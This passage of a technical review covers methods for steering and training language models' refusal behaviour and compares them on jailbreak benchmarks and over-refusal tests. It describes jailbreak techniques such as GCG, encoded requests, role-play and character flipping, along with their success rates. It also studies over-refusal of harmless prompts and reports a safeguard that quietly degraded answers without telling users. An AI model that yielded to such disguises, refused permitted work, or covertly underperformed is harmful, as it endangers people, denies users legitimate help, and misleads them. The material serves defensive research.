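| Disguised harmful | (3, 2, 0.3) | (0.9, 0, 1.2) | 30% |

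The new harmless prompt has 0.5 on the third axis, so AlphaSteer adds half of $r$ to its activation. If the model refuses once at least 40% of $r$ is added, it refuses this prompt and answers the disguised harmful one. A high enough λ would make it refuse both and a low enough λ would make it answer both, but no λ makes it answer the harmless prompt and refuse the harmful one.

The score $w \cdot h$, the third number in this example, works as a classifier without a cutoff, and like any classifier it can rank unfamiliar prompts wrongly. A CAST-style test with a cutoff of 0.4 on the same score would make the same two mistakes, but it would add all of $r$ to the harmless prompt and none to the harmful one.

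### Results on attacks and general ability

Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, applying seven jailbreak methods to 100 harmful questions from AdvBench. The methods included GCG, PAIR, Cipher (which hides requests in a code) and ReNeLLM (which presents them as tasks such as improving a program). None of the seven appeared in the data used to fit Δ, although half of the 2,000 harmful training prompts came from another collection of jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé's proposed remedy for fixed vectors has not yet been tested with whole families of attacks held out in this way.

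The baselines were CAST, Surgical (the method behind PartialOR), Jailbreak Antidote (which adjusts selected parts of the activation along a safety direction), and Circuit Breaker (which trains small weight changes to disrupt harmful responses). Sheng and colleagues also added $r$ to every prompt. The first figure for each model in the table is the average share of attacks refused, recalculated from the results for each attack because several printed averages don't match them. The second is a general score out of 100, which averages the share of harmless XSTest questions answered, accuracy on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems, and a comparison of ordinary answers in which the unmodified model scores 50.

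| Method | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 49.4% / 67.1 | 20.6% / 77.6 | 24.7% / 63.8 |
| $r$ added to every prompt | 100% / 29.1 | 100% / 19.7 | 99.4% / 2.4 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 77.0% / 64.0 | 47.1% / 63.9 | 29.9% / 53.4 |
| Surgical | 82.9% / 59.3 | 80.3% / 53.5 | 34.3% / 59.2 |
| CAST | 83.1% / 30.2 | 67.3% / 30.1 | 73.0% / 25.3 |
| Circuit Breaker | 84.4% / 43.6 | 86.6% / 33.9 | 70.1% / 58.4 |
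| AlphaSteer | 92.7% / 67.3 | 97.3% / 75.9 | 98.1% / 62.4 |

With AlphaSteer, the models refused nearly as many attacks as with the fixed vector and kept almost all of their general score. The weakest result was for Llama on Cipher, where it refused 63% of the attacks. AlphaSteer did not reduce over-refusal. The share of harmless XSTest questions answered fell on every model, by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points.

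The scores against attacks may be somewhat too high for all the methods, because GPT-4o labeled each response either a rejection or a successful jailbreak and had no label for nonsense. In one published example, Llama with the fixed vector replied to an encoded request with scrambled text. The fixed vector has a perfect score on that type of attack, so GPT-4o presumably counted the scrambled reply as a rejection.

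Sheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse harmful prompts, using the same amount of data. The fine-tuned model refused 68.6% of the attacks and had a general score of 56.9. Fine-tuning took 20 minutes, while fitting AlphaSteer took 90 seconds. The comparison covers only one training recipe, so it doesn't show that steering beats refusal training in general.

### Harmless prompts unlike the training data

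CAST's low general scores in the table come largely from mathematics, where all three models scored 0% on both problem sets. Sheng and colleagues found that, on Llama, most maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so CAST applied the refusal vector to them. The problems are harmless, but they differ from the harmless prompts used to set the threshold.

AlphaSteer did much better on a similar test. Sheng and colleagues removed all the maths from its harmless training data and refitted Δ. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 84% for Llama, but fell from 95% to 91% for Qwen and from 79% to 78% for Gemma.

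To explain this, they measured coverage, the share of an activation's squared length that lies within the main directions used by the harmless training prompts. Average coverage for maths problems was 0.97 with maths in the training data and still 0.92 without it. At a coverage of 0.92, the part of the activation outside those directions is about 28% as long as the whole activation, since it has 8% of the squared length. This part causes an edit only where it aligns with $w$, which may be why it did so little damage despite its size. Coverage is easy to compute, so an operator could check it on a new type of prompt before relying on AlphaSteer.

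The amount of harmless data mattered much more than the missing subject. These are the results for Llama:

| Harmless training prompts | Attacks refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| 3,000 | 92.1% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 48% |

In theory, the guarantee is strongest with 1,000 training prompts. Their activations span at most 1,000 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so there is a true null space, and at the usual 60% setting the edit is exactly zero on every training prompt. Yet the steered model answered fewer than half of the harmless XSTest questions. The guarantee covers only activations within the space spanned by the training prompts, and the activations of new prompts may lie partly outside it.

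Sheng and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the linear fit with a small neural network, which is more flexible. Llama then answered only 63.6% of the harmless XSTest questions. The researchers suggest the network may have overfitted.

### Attacks unlike the training data

The seven held-out attack methods are good evidence that the score detects unfamiliar disguises, but a further test with FlipAttack, which reverses or rearranges the characters or words of a request, shows that the margin can be narrow. On three FlipAttack variants, Llama with AlphaSteer refused 84% to 100% of requests at the default strength of 0.5, 18% to 88% at 0.45, and 0% to 15% at 0.4. At the default strength, these requests evidently received barely enough of the refusal vector, so a disguise with a slightly lower score could avoid refusal.

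Sheng and colleagues also used GCG to optimise attack strings against the steered model, with full access to the steering method. After 200 steps, AlphaSteer still refused 95.5% of the requests, compared with 79.5% for the fixed vector and 57.5% for the unmodified model. They attribute AlphaSteer's higher refusal rate to the more complex geometry that the attack has to overcome, although the edit at each layer is only a multiple of one vector. GCG's strings may also be so unlike ordinary text that they raise $w \cdot h$, which would strengthen the push towards refusal. An adaptive attack written in fluent language would test this explanation.

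### Energy Landscape Steering

AlphaSteer varies how far it pushes, but not in which direction. Jiang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy*, a paper presented at ACL 2026, let both vary. Their method, Energy Landscape Steering (ELS), trains a small neural network for each layer that assigns every activation a number called its energy. Training lowers the energy of activations from good responses, meaning answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones. It raises the energy of activations from over-refusals and from answers to harmful prompts. As the model generates each token, ELS moves the activation a little way downhill:

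$$h' = h - \eta\,\nabla E(h)$$

The gradient $\nabla E(h)$ points in the direction in which energy $E$ rises fastest, and η sets the step size. ELS has no explicit condition, but its edits are small where the energy is nearly flat and grow as it gets steeper.

Jiang and colleagues prove that a small enough step lowers the energy, but not that lower energy means a better response to an unfamiliar prompt. The training objective only compares the energies of good and bad activations. It doesn't require the energy to be nearly flat around the good ones, so experiments have to test whether ELS avoids steering on ordinary prompts.

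The networks learned from 2,000 prompts in CARES-21K, a set of harmless and harmful medical requests. All the main tests came from other sources, so they measure performance outside the fitting data. The table gives the share of prompts answered before and after steering.

| Model | OR-Bench, hard | XSTest, harmless | JailbreakBench, harmful | HarmBench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% → 82.6% | 85.2% → 97.6% | 10.0% → 10.0% | 10.7% → 9.4% |
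| Llama-2-7B | 14.8% → 78.4% | 13.6% → 72.0% | 3.0% → 3.0% | 1.6% → 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% → 80.6% | 95.6% → 95.6% | 12.0% → 11.0% | 28.3% → 23.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1% → 84.8% | 95.2% → 96.4% | 14.0% → 10.0% | 20.1% → 18.9% |

Over-refusal fell sharply on both Llama models, with almost no change in how often they answered plain harmful requests. MMLU accuracy did not change on any model. The effect on jailbreaks was uneven. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 67.5% to 20.7% on WildJailbreak, but only from 22.3% to 21.9% on adversarial prompts from WildGuard's test set. In attacks spread over several turns, it fell from 76% to 32%, compared with 40% for both CAST and AlphaSteer. That test covered only 50 harmful goals, so the gap between 40% and 32% is four goals.

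The choice of training data does not seem to matter much. When Jiang and colleagues trained the networks on WildJailbreak instead, Llama-3.1-8B answered 83.7% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, about the same share as with the medical data.

Jiang and colleagues used phrases such as "I cannot" both to label the training responses and to score the main tests, so the networks could have learned to avoid those phrases rather than refusals. The prompt labels may also be unreliable. The paper's example of a harmless training prompt is a question about how to break into a network and distribute patients' private health information, so either the example or its label is wrong.

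The comparison with other steering methods is hard to interpret because Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they set up AlphaSteer or CAST. In their tests, AlphaSteer raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance on OR-Bench by 20 percentage points, although Sheng and colleagues designed it to leave harmless prompts as they are. CAST scored 30.6% on MATH, close to the unmodified model's 31.8%, but it scored zero in Sheng and colleagues' tests. This difference suggests that CAST's failure on mathematics depends on how researchers choose its condition.

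### Category vectors from refusal tokens

In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) separated the decision to refuse from the reason for refusing. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned to begin each response with one of six special tokens. One token marks an answer, and the other five mark refusals, with one for unsafe requests and one for each of the four other reasons that Joad and colleagues studied, such as incomplete requests.

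To compute one vector per category, they added the matching refusal token to the end of prompts from CoCoNot, averaged the activations at that token, and subtracted the average activation at the answer token after harmless prompts. Each vector therefore captures the difference between the two tokens as well as between the prompts, which may help it represent the decision to refuse.

A linear classifier, also trained on CoCoNot, uses the prompt's activation to determine whether to steer towards refusal or away from it. The steering vector is the one for the refusal token to which the model assigns the highest probability. On average across safety benchmarks, this method reduced over-refusal by 13.70% and increased refusals of harmful prompts by 14.17%. With a single vector learned from a combination of all five categories, the figures were 8.93% and 12.86%. Alagharu and colleagues report that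 this combined vector also transferred to other models with the same architecture without further training.

Separate vectors did better, but the researchers also fitted the two versions differently, so the categories may not have caused the improvement. Joad and colleagues found that vectors from CoCoNot's categories changed the reasons models gave for refusing more than they changed the balance between wanted and unwanted refusals. Selecting the right category may therefore matter most for giving users an accurate explanation.

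If the classifier misses a harmful prompt, the method, like SCANS, pushes the model towards answering it, whereas CAST would leave that prompt unsteered. But the method can correct over-refusals, which CAST in its basic form cannot. The method also needs a model trained to produce refusal tokens, so an operator can't apply the whole procedure to an ordinary chat model without retraining it.

### Does the trade-off disappear?

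Sheng and colleagues varied the share of directions that AlphaSteer treats as unused by harmless prompts. A larger share gives the method more room to detect harmful prompts but protects fewer of the directions that harmless prompts use. The results for Llama, with attack averages recalculated as before, show how much these methods improve on a fixed vector and where the trade-off remains.

| Share treated as unused | Attacks refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered | GSM8K |
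|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.9% | 92.8% | 81% |
| 30% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 80% |
| 60% | 92.7% | 91.2% | 84% |
| 90% | 97.9% | 88.4% | 78% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 78.0% | 33% |

Between 10% and 30%, the model's refusal rate on attacks rose by 10 percentage points with almost no side effects, which a fixed vector could not have achieved. Above 60%, further gains in safety came with more over-refusal and, eventually, a collapse in arithmetic accuracy. The trade-off remains, but it now depends on how well the condition separates the prompts, which it does well for familiar kinds of prompt.

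On balance, conditional methods make fewer mistakes than a fixed vector, but their remaining mistakes are harder to predict because they depend on which prompts the condition has learned from. The best evidence that this improvement carries over to new inputs is that AlphaSteer worked on attack methods missing from its training data and ELS transferred from medical prompts to general ones. The remaining errors seem to come from the condition itself, and the best evidence for this is that CAST refused maths problems and AlphaSteer performed worse when it had too few harmless examples.

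The tests of AlphaSteer and ELS used disguised harmful requests and plainly worded harmless ones. A condition that detected only the disguise would do well on these tests, but it would make the model refuse people who write in unusual ways for ordinary reasons. A more demanding test would include harmless requests in the same disguises as the attacks, such as a cake recipe written in code or an innocent role-play.

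## Training refusal with three objectives, then steering the results

Training depends on its examples, just as conditional steering depends on the harmful and harmless prompts that researchers fit it to. But training changes the model's weights, so the model could learn distinctions that an added vector cannot make. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse, using three objectives, and then steered the trained models. Their experiment shows how training performs on unfamiliar prompts and whether the way a model learned to refuse affects how it responds to steering.

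### Three training signals

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example responses. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$ with $T$ tokens, training lowers this loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The training examples pair harmful prompts with safe responses and ordinary prompts with helpful ones. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each token of these responses. It has no term for harmful answers, which become less likely only because the safe responses become more likely.

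Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning uses the same loss, but each example response starts with a written judgement of whether the request is harmful. Because the judgement comes first, the answer can depend on it. GPT-4o wrote the judgements for the dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used. In one published response, the trained Gemma model was asked which symptoms to fake to get amphetamines. It first wrote that the request was harmful because it involved deceiving a doctor, and then refused.

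Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It adds a second term to the SFT loss for the chosen response:

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \beta \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\text{odds}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

$P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, σ is the logistic function, and Nguyen and colleagues set β to 0.1. Suppose two models both give the chosen refusal a $P$ of 0.6, but the first gives the harmful answer 0.5 and the second gives it 0.2. Both have an SFT loss of 0.51, so SFT treats them alike. The odds of the refusal are 1.5 for both models, and the odds of the harmful answer are 1 and 0.25, so the ratios are 1.5 and 6. The extra logarithmic term is then 0.51 for the first model and 0.15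 for the second, so ORPO pushes the first model harder to make the harmful answer less likely.

### How well the comparison is controlled

Nguyen and colleagues trained all the weights of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, with three passes through the data. For SFT and reasoning, they used 16,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safety-related questions. ORPO also needs rejected responses, so they matched the 4,000 prompts with the original BeaverTails data, which gave a training set of 11,179 prompts. With batches of 128, ORPO took about 260 weight updates and each of the other two took about 470.

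The paper describes the training data as fixed across the objectives, but ORPO's data was different. The paper's description implies that it contained no Alpaca instructions. A model trained only on safety questions might refuse more of everything, so the data could partly explain why ORPO stopped more attacks. The data is less likely to explain any reduction in over-refusal. The comparison between SFT and reasoning is cleaner because both used the same prompts.

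To measure safety, Nguyen and colleagues used 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT (60 plain requests and 60 in each of six disguises), with Llama Guard 3 as judge. They measured over-refusal on the 250 harmless XSTest questions by checking responses for stock refusal phrases. The table gives their results with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
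|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 65.5% (61.0–69.8) | 55.5% (53.3–57.6) | 6.0% (3.2–8.8) |
| Llama, SFT | 34.3% (31.2–40.5) | 47.8% (45.6–49.9) | 59.6% (54.0–65.2) |
| Llama, reasoning | 6.7% (4.5–9.0) | 45.3% (43.0–47.4) | 42.8% (36.8–48.8) |
| Llama, ORPO | 1.2% (0.2–2.4) | 21.8% (20.1–23.6) | 34.4% (28.8–40.0) |
| Gemma, base | 72.1% (67.9–76.4) | 59.1% (56.9–61.2) | 0.4% (0.0–1.2) |
| Gemma, SFT | 31.0% (26.4–35.2) | 44.2% (41.8–46.0) | 36.0% (30.4–41.6) |
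| Gemma, reasoning | 7.9% (5.5–10.5) | 38.6% (36.5–40.4) | 0.8% (0.0–2.0) |
| Gemma, ORPO | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) | 3.4% (2.6–4.2) | 31.6% (25.2–37.6) |
| Qwen, base | 33.3% (28.8–37.9) | 51.2% (49.1–53.4) | 17.2% (12.8–22.0) |
| Qwen, SFT | 7.4% (5.0–10.0) | 35.3% (33.2–37.0) | 62.4% (56.8–68.0) |
| Qwen, reasoning | 4.3% (2.6–6.4) | 36.6% (34.5–38.7) | 24.0% (18.4–29.6) |
| Qwen, ORPO | 3.8% (2.1–5.7) | 18.8% (17.1–20.5) | 32.0% (26.8–37.6) |

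### Training makes the same kinds of mistake

SFT raised over-refusal by 36 to 54 percentage points, yet 35% to 48% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded. Most of the harmless training examples were plain Alpaca instructions, which rarely contain alarming words, so the models may have learned to refuse prompts that contain them. This would be the lexical overfitting that Röttger and colleagues suspected in Llama 2.

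The trade-off between safety and over-refusal is clearest in Gemma. After training on reasoning, Gemma refused 0.8% of the harmless questions but gave harmful responses to 38.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts. After ORPO, it refused 31.6% of the harmless questions and gave harmful responses to 3.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Llama showed no such trade-off, because ORPO had lower rates than reasoning training on all three tests. ORPO also had lower rates than SFT on every test in every model, though some of the intervals overlap. A poor training method can therefore be worse on both safety and over-refusal, as can a poorly chosen steering vector.

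Gemma's result with reasoning is still impressive because success on StrongREJECT fell from 72.1% to 7.9% while over-refusal stayed about the same as in the base model. Training made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which a fixed vector can't do. Phrase matching probably didn't miss many refusals, because a published refusal from this model contains "I cannot", which is on the list of matched phrases. The benefit was much smaller for Llama and Qwen, which still refused 42.8% and 24.0% of the harmless questions after the same training.

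This improvement did not carry over well to unfamiliar attacks. Llama trained on reasoning gave harmful responses to 6.7% of the StrongREJECT prompts but 45.3% of the WildJailbreak prompts, only 10 percentage points fewer than the base model. Gemma showed the same gap. Most StrongREJECT prompts were disguised too, so the models learned to resist some disguises, but not the more varied ones in WildJailbreak. The same disguise that misleads a model that answers directly can also mislead written reasoning. In one WildJailbreak example, Llama's reasoning classified a request for coded misinformation about a public figure as creative writing and therefore safe.

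The results by type of attack also differed between models. Llama after SFT gave harmful responses to 65% of role-play attacks and to 56.7% of attacks that ask the model to begin by offering to help. Qwen was better at refusing these but worse with encoded requests. Its base version gave harmful responses to over 70% of requests written with shifted letters or without vowels. Even after ORPO, 11 of the 60 requests without vowels (18.3%) succeeded, accounting for most of the model's failures, which numbered about 16 across all 420 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues treat these comparisons as preliminary because there were only 60 prompts per type.

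### How the objectives changed refusal inside the models

Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference-in-means refusal direction for each trained model. In all three architectures, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after reasoning training. They then used activation patching to look for the parts of the network that cause refusal. This method runs the model on a harmful prompt, replaces one activation with the matching activation from a harmless prompt, and measures how far the model shifts from refusal toward answering.

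Suppose the logit for a refusal opening is 4 higher than the logit for an answer on the harmful prompt and 2 lower on the harmless one, a gap of 6 points between the prompts. If replacing one layer's activation reduces the difference on the harmful prompt from 4 to 1, that layer accounts for 3 of the 6 points, so its effect is 0.5. A negative effect means that the component normally makes refusal less likely.

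In Llama, the largest effect after SFT was −0.33, from one attention head (a part of a layer that moves information between tokens). After training on reasoning, the largest was 0.90, from the last layer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. ORPO spread the effect over several feed-forward blocks. In Gemma, all the components tested had effects of 0.24 to 0.47 after both SFT and ORPO, but the effects were uneven after training on reasoning. These tests covered only parts of the five most influential layers, so refusal that looks evenly spread there might still be concentrated in the network as a whole.

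### Steering the trained models

Nguyen and colleagues then added each model's refusal direction to its activations. For Gemma and Qwen, they tried this at five "recognition layers", where the direction was longest relative to the activations, and at five "execution layers", which had the largest effects in the patching test. The table compares steering strengths of 0 and 20, using 250 WildJailbreak prompts and 200 MMLU questions.

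| Model and training | Layers steered | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | Recognition | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, SFT | Execution | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning | Recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning | Execution | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Gemma, ORPO | Overlapping | 3.2% → 2.8% | 45.0% → 47.0% |
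| Qwen, SFT | Recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, SFT | Execution | 31.2% → 20.4% | 58.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, reasoning | Overlapping | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Recognition | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |
| Qwen, ORPO | Execution | 18.8% → 8.4% | 57.0% → 56.5% |

Steering made Gemma trained on reasoning considerably safer without lowering its accuracy. It also made Qwen trained with SFT or ORPO safer, but applying the vector at the recognition layers sharply reduced accuracy. Steering had little effect on Qwen trained on reasoning or Gemma trained with ORPO, though the latter had little room to improve because only 3.2% of attacks succeeded before steering.

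How much accuracy Qwen lost depended on the steering strength. After SFT, a strength of 10 at the recognition layers cut attack success from 32.8% to 15.6% and left MMLU accuracy at 59.5%. That attack success rate is slightly below the 18.8% that ORPO achieved on the full WildJailbreak set, so SFT with moderate steering can apparently match ORPO, the better training method, on this measure. But Nguyen and colleagues did not report over-refusal when they steered towards refusal. The SFT version of Qwen refused 62.4% of harmless XSTest questions before steering, and the earlier results with fixed vectors suggest that steering would have raised this figure.

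They did report over-refusal when they steered in the other direction. In Gemma after ORPO, over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, and attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen after SFT, over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. The Gemma result is one of the better ones for a fixed vector, although the model still refused about a fifth of the harmless questions.

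Small differences in these results mean little. A steering strength of 0 adds nothing, so the choice of layers shouldn't matter, yet Qwen's accuracy after ORPO was 49.5% in one zero-strength test and 57.0% in the other, a difference of 15 questions out of 200. All the steering results come from single runs, and in a separate check, the same model switched from refusal to compliance on 18 of 256 harmless prompts between two runs.

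Nguyen and colleagues conclude that recognition layers are consistently the better place to steer, but for Qwen after ORPO, steering the execution layers reduced attacks slightly more and preserved accuracy. The comparison may also be unfair, because their formulas use the same symbol for the vector they add and for the direction divided by the average activation length. If these are the same vector, it is longest at the recognition layers by definition, so the same steering strength makes a larger change there.

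### Why Llama's accuracy collapsed

Llama lost accuracy much sooner than the other models:

| Strength | Llama, SFT | Llama, reasoning | Llama, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between Llama's representations of safety and general knowledge, and they take Gemma's stable accuracy as evidence that its representations of the two are separate. A simpler explanation is that a steering strength of 10 is very high for Llama and low for Gemma, judging by the strengths that Joad and colleagues used.

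Guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scores zero has probably stopped giving gradable answers rather than lost knowledge. It may have refused the questions or produced nonsense. A fairer comparison would adjust the steering strength for each model so that the effect on refusal is the same, then compare accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues tried steering single attention heads in three trained models, and it did not work in any of them. In Gemma after ORPO, steering meant to reduce over-refusal raised it from 30.8% to 33.2%, and they suggest that other components compensated for the change. In Llama after SFT, the model repeated the word "I" at a steering strength of 20, but it also only repeated the user's question at a strength of 0. Adding zero cannot change an activation, so the intervention software was probably faulty, and the test can't be used to judge the head.

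### Does every objective have to give something up?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safe refusal should have three properties, and that none of their objectives produced all of them:

- Refusal should not depend on a few components, because an attacker could disable those.
- Steering towards safety should not damage the model's other abilities.
- Small, local edits should be enough to correct mistakes.

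The first and third properties conflict almost by definition, whatever the training method. If ten components contribute equally to refusal, an edit that removes one weakens refusal by only a tenth. If a single component contributes 90%, one edit is enough to correct the model or to disable its refusals.

The experiments are weaker evidence that no objective can have all three. Gemma trained with ORPO is nearly a counterexample. Its refusal was evenly spread over the tested components, steering preserved its accuracy, and adding a vector at a few layers removed about a third of its over-refusal. Nguyen and colleagues say it fails the second property because it over-refuses, but they defined that property by whether steering preserves ability. It fails the third only if a local edit has to target a single component.

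They also say that models trained on reasoning are partly correctable but need more compute to run, because they write out their reasoning before answering. This drawback is separate from the three properties. They did not try editing single heads in any model trained on reasoning, so their results show only that no objective demonstrated all three properties in these tests, not that none can. They leave larger models, and any combination of reasoning with preference training, to future work.

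### Safe completions

All three objectives teach a model either to refuse or to answer, whereas OpenAI has moved towards training that scores the content of the response, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes. The model first learns from examples in which it reasons about OpenAI's written policies. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful responses, including indirect help such as a safer alternative, and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to the severity of the potential harm.

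Suppose a user asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. The scores below are invented, and each is a helpfulness score minus a penalty for harm.

| Response | Helpfulness | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for producing a large amount of gas | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Combinations to avoid, and what to do after an accident | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

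The trainer doesn't have to decide whether the user is curious or malicious, because the third response is acceptable in both cases. This makes the method most useful for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which are also the ones most likely to cause over-refusal.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer on such questions and much more helpful than the earlier o3, and that its mistakes were less severe. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how much the training contributed. Safe completions also did better in OpenAI's controlled experiments, but the evidence comes from the company that developed the method.

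Steering can aim for a similar result. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping a model's decision to refuse while steering the wording towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. It contrasts this with SafeSteer, an earlier method that steers towards safe content and away from refusal.

### Over-refusal in current products

The large developers report over-refusal in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards, but each company uses its own prompts, so the results are hard to compare. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often responses comply with OpenAI's safety policies and, separately, how helpful the model is on legitimate requests. Astra did better on both than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The card shows this in a chart, but the accompanying text gives no over-refusal rate.

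Anthropic describes the over-refusal rate of Claude Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model. For a sense of scale, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* lists refusal rates on harmless requests for three 2025 models: 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates aren't comparable with the 31.6% for Gemma after ORPO, which comes from XSTest.

The trade-off still appears in products. When Anthropic tested cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

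Safeguards outside the model can also cause refusals that a test of the model alone would miss. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the system card for a model released in June, reports very low rates of over-refusal in the areas covered by its general usage policy. But separate classifiers flag requests on certain topics, including biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's apps send those requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Another company, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic acknowledges that it put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner.

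Developers can also test refusal training on attacks that weren't used in it. OpenAI drew half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests for Astra from an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these are the same fixed tests, the comparison is biased toward Astra, because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models.

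### Steering in deployed products

No large developer is publicly known to steer refusal in a deployed product. The closest case is an early safeguard in Claude Fable 5 against requests to help develop competing frontier models. In the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026) in *10th June 2026*, Anthropic said the safeguard would limit the model's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" without telling the user. The wording doesn't establish whether Anthropic used steering vectors, and the safeguard was meant to make answers less useful rather than to make the model refuse. By June 11, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic had replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model.

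For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's activations to detect cyber abuse. These classifiers resemble the check that conditional steering uses to decide when to steer, but they leave the activations unchanged.

OpenAI has also used training to get one of the main benefits of steering, a refusal threshold that an operator can adjust without retraining. Astra's refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, so one copy of the model can treat different users differently, as it could with different steering strengths. But OpenAI had to build in that ability during training.

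## Putting the steering effect into the weights

Some methods use a steering direction to decide how to change a model's weights, so the finished model runs without any intervention. For refusal, this matters less than whether the model separates harmful prompts from pseudo-harmful ones better than a fixed vector can.

Moving the steering vector into the weights doesn't by itself reduce over-refusal. A layer's bias is a constant added to its output for every input, so adding αv to the bias has the same effect as adding αv after the layer, as ordinary steering does.

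To do better than a fixed vector, the weight change has to affect different prompts differently. Suppose a layer computes its output by multiplying a matrix $W$ by the values of two internal features. The values are (1, 0) for a pseudo-harmful prompt and (0, 1) for a harmful one. Training can change $W$ so that the first feature subtracts the refusal vector and the second adds it. But if a disguised harmful request has the values (0.9, 0.1), the same change subtracts 0.8 of the refusal vector and pushes the model towards answering. Training can therefore learn a distinction that a fixed vector can't express, but still misapply it to unfamiliar prompts.

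*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) compares fine-tuning with steering for a block that computes $x + WF(x)$, where $x$ is the incoming residual stream. Fine-tuning the block changes only $WF(x)$, while steering after the block acts on the whole sum. Each can produce functions that the other can't, and training both together outperformed training either alone on real datasets.

### Adding an unwanted trait during training

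Fine-tuning data can teach a model unwanted habits, such as flattering the user. In preventative steering, developers add a vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards. Because the vector already makes the model show the trait, fitting the training examples requires little change to the weights in that direction.

Suppose a model shows a trait in 10% of its responses, and 90% of the training responses show it. In log-odds, the model has to move from −2.2 to 2.2, a shift of 4.4. If training continues until the steered model matches the data, the weights learn whatever part of the shift the vector doesn't supply:

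| Shift from the vector | Shift learned by the weights | Trait after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 90% |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 4.4 | 0 | 10% |
| 6.0 | −1.6 | 2% |
| −2.0 | 6.4 | 99% |

In the fourth row, the vector overshoots, so the weights learn to suppress the trait. The last row shows the reverse method. Subtracting the vector for a wanted trait makes the weights learn that trait more strongly.

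Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give a more general version of this argument. It covers training that maximises a reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. The best model under that objective satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x, y) + K(x)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $c_i$ measures how strongly response $y$ shows concept $i$, β is the strength of the penalty, and $K$ depends only on the prompt. If steering already raises the probability of responses with an unwanted concept by as much as that concept's term would, the model learns nothing more from that term during training. The sum assumes that the concepts are independent, which is doubtful for any trait whose direction overlaps with refusal.

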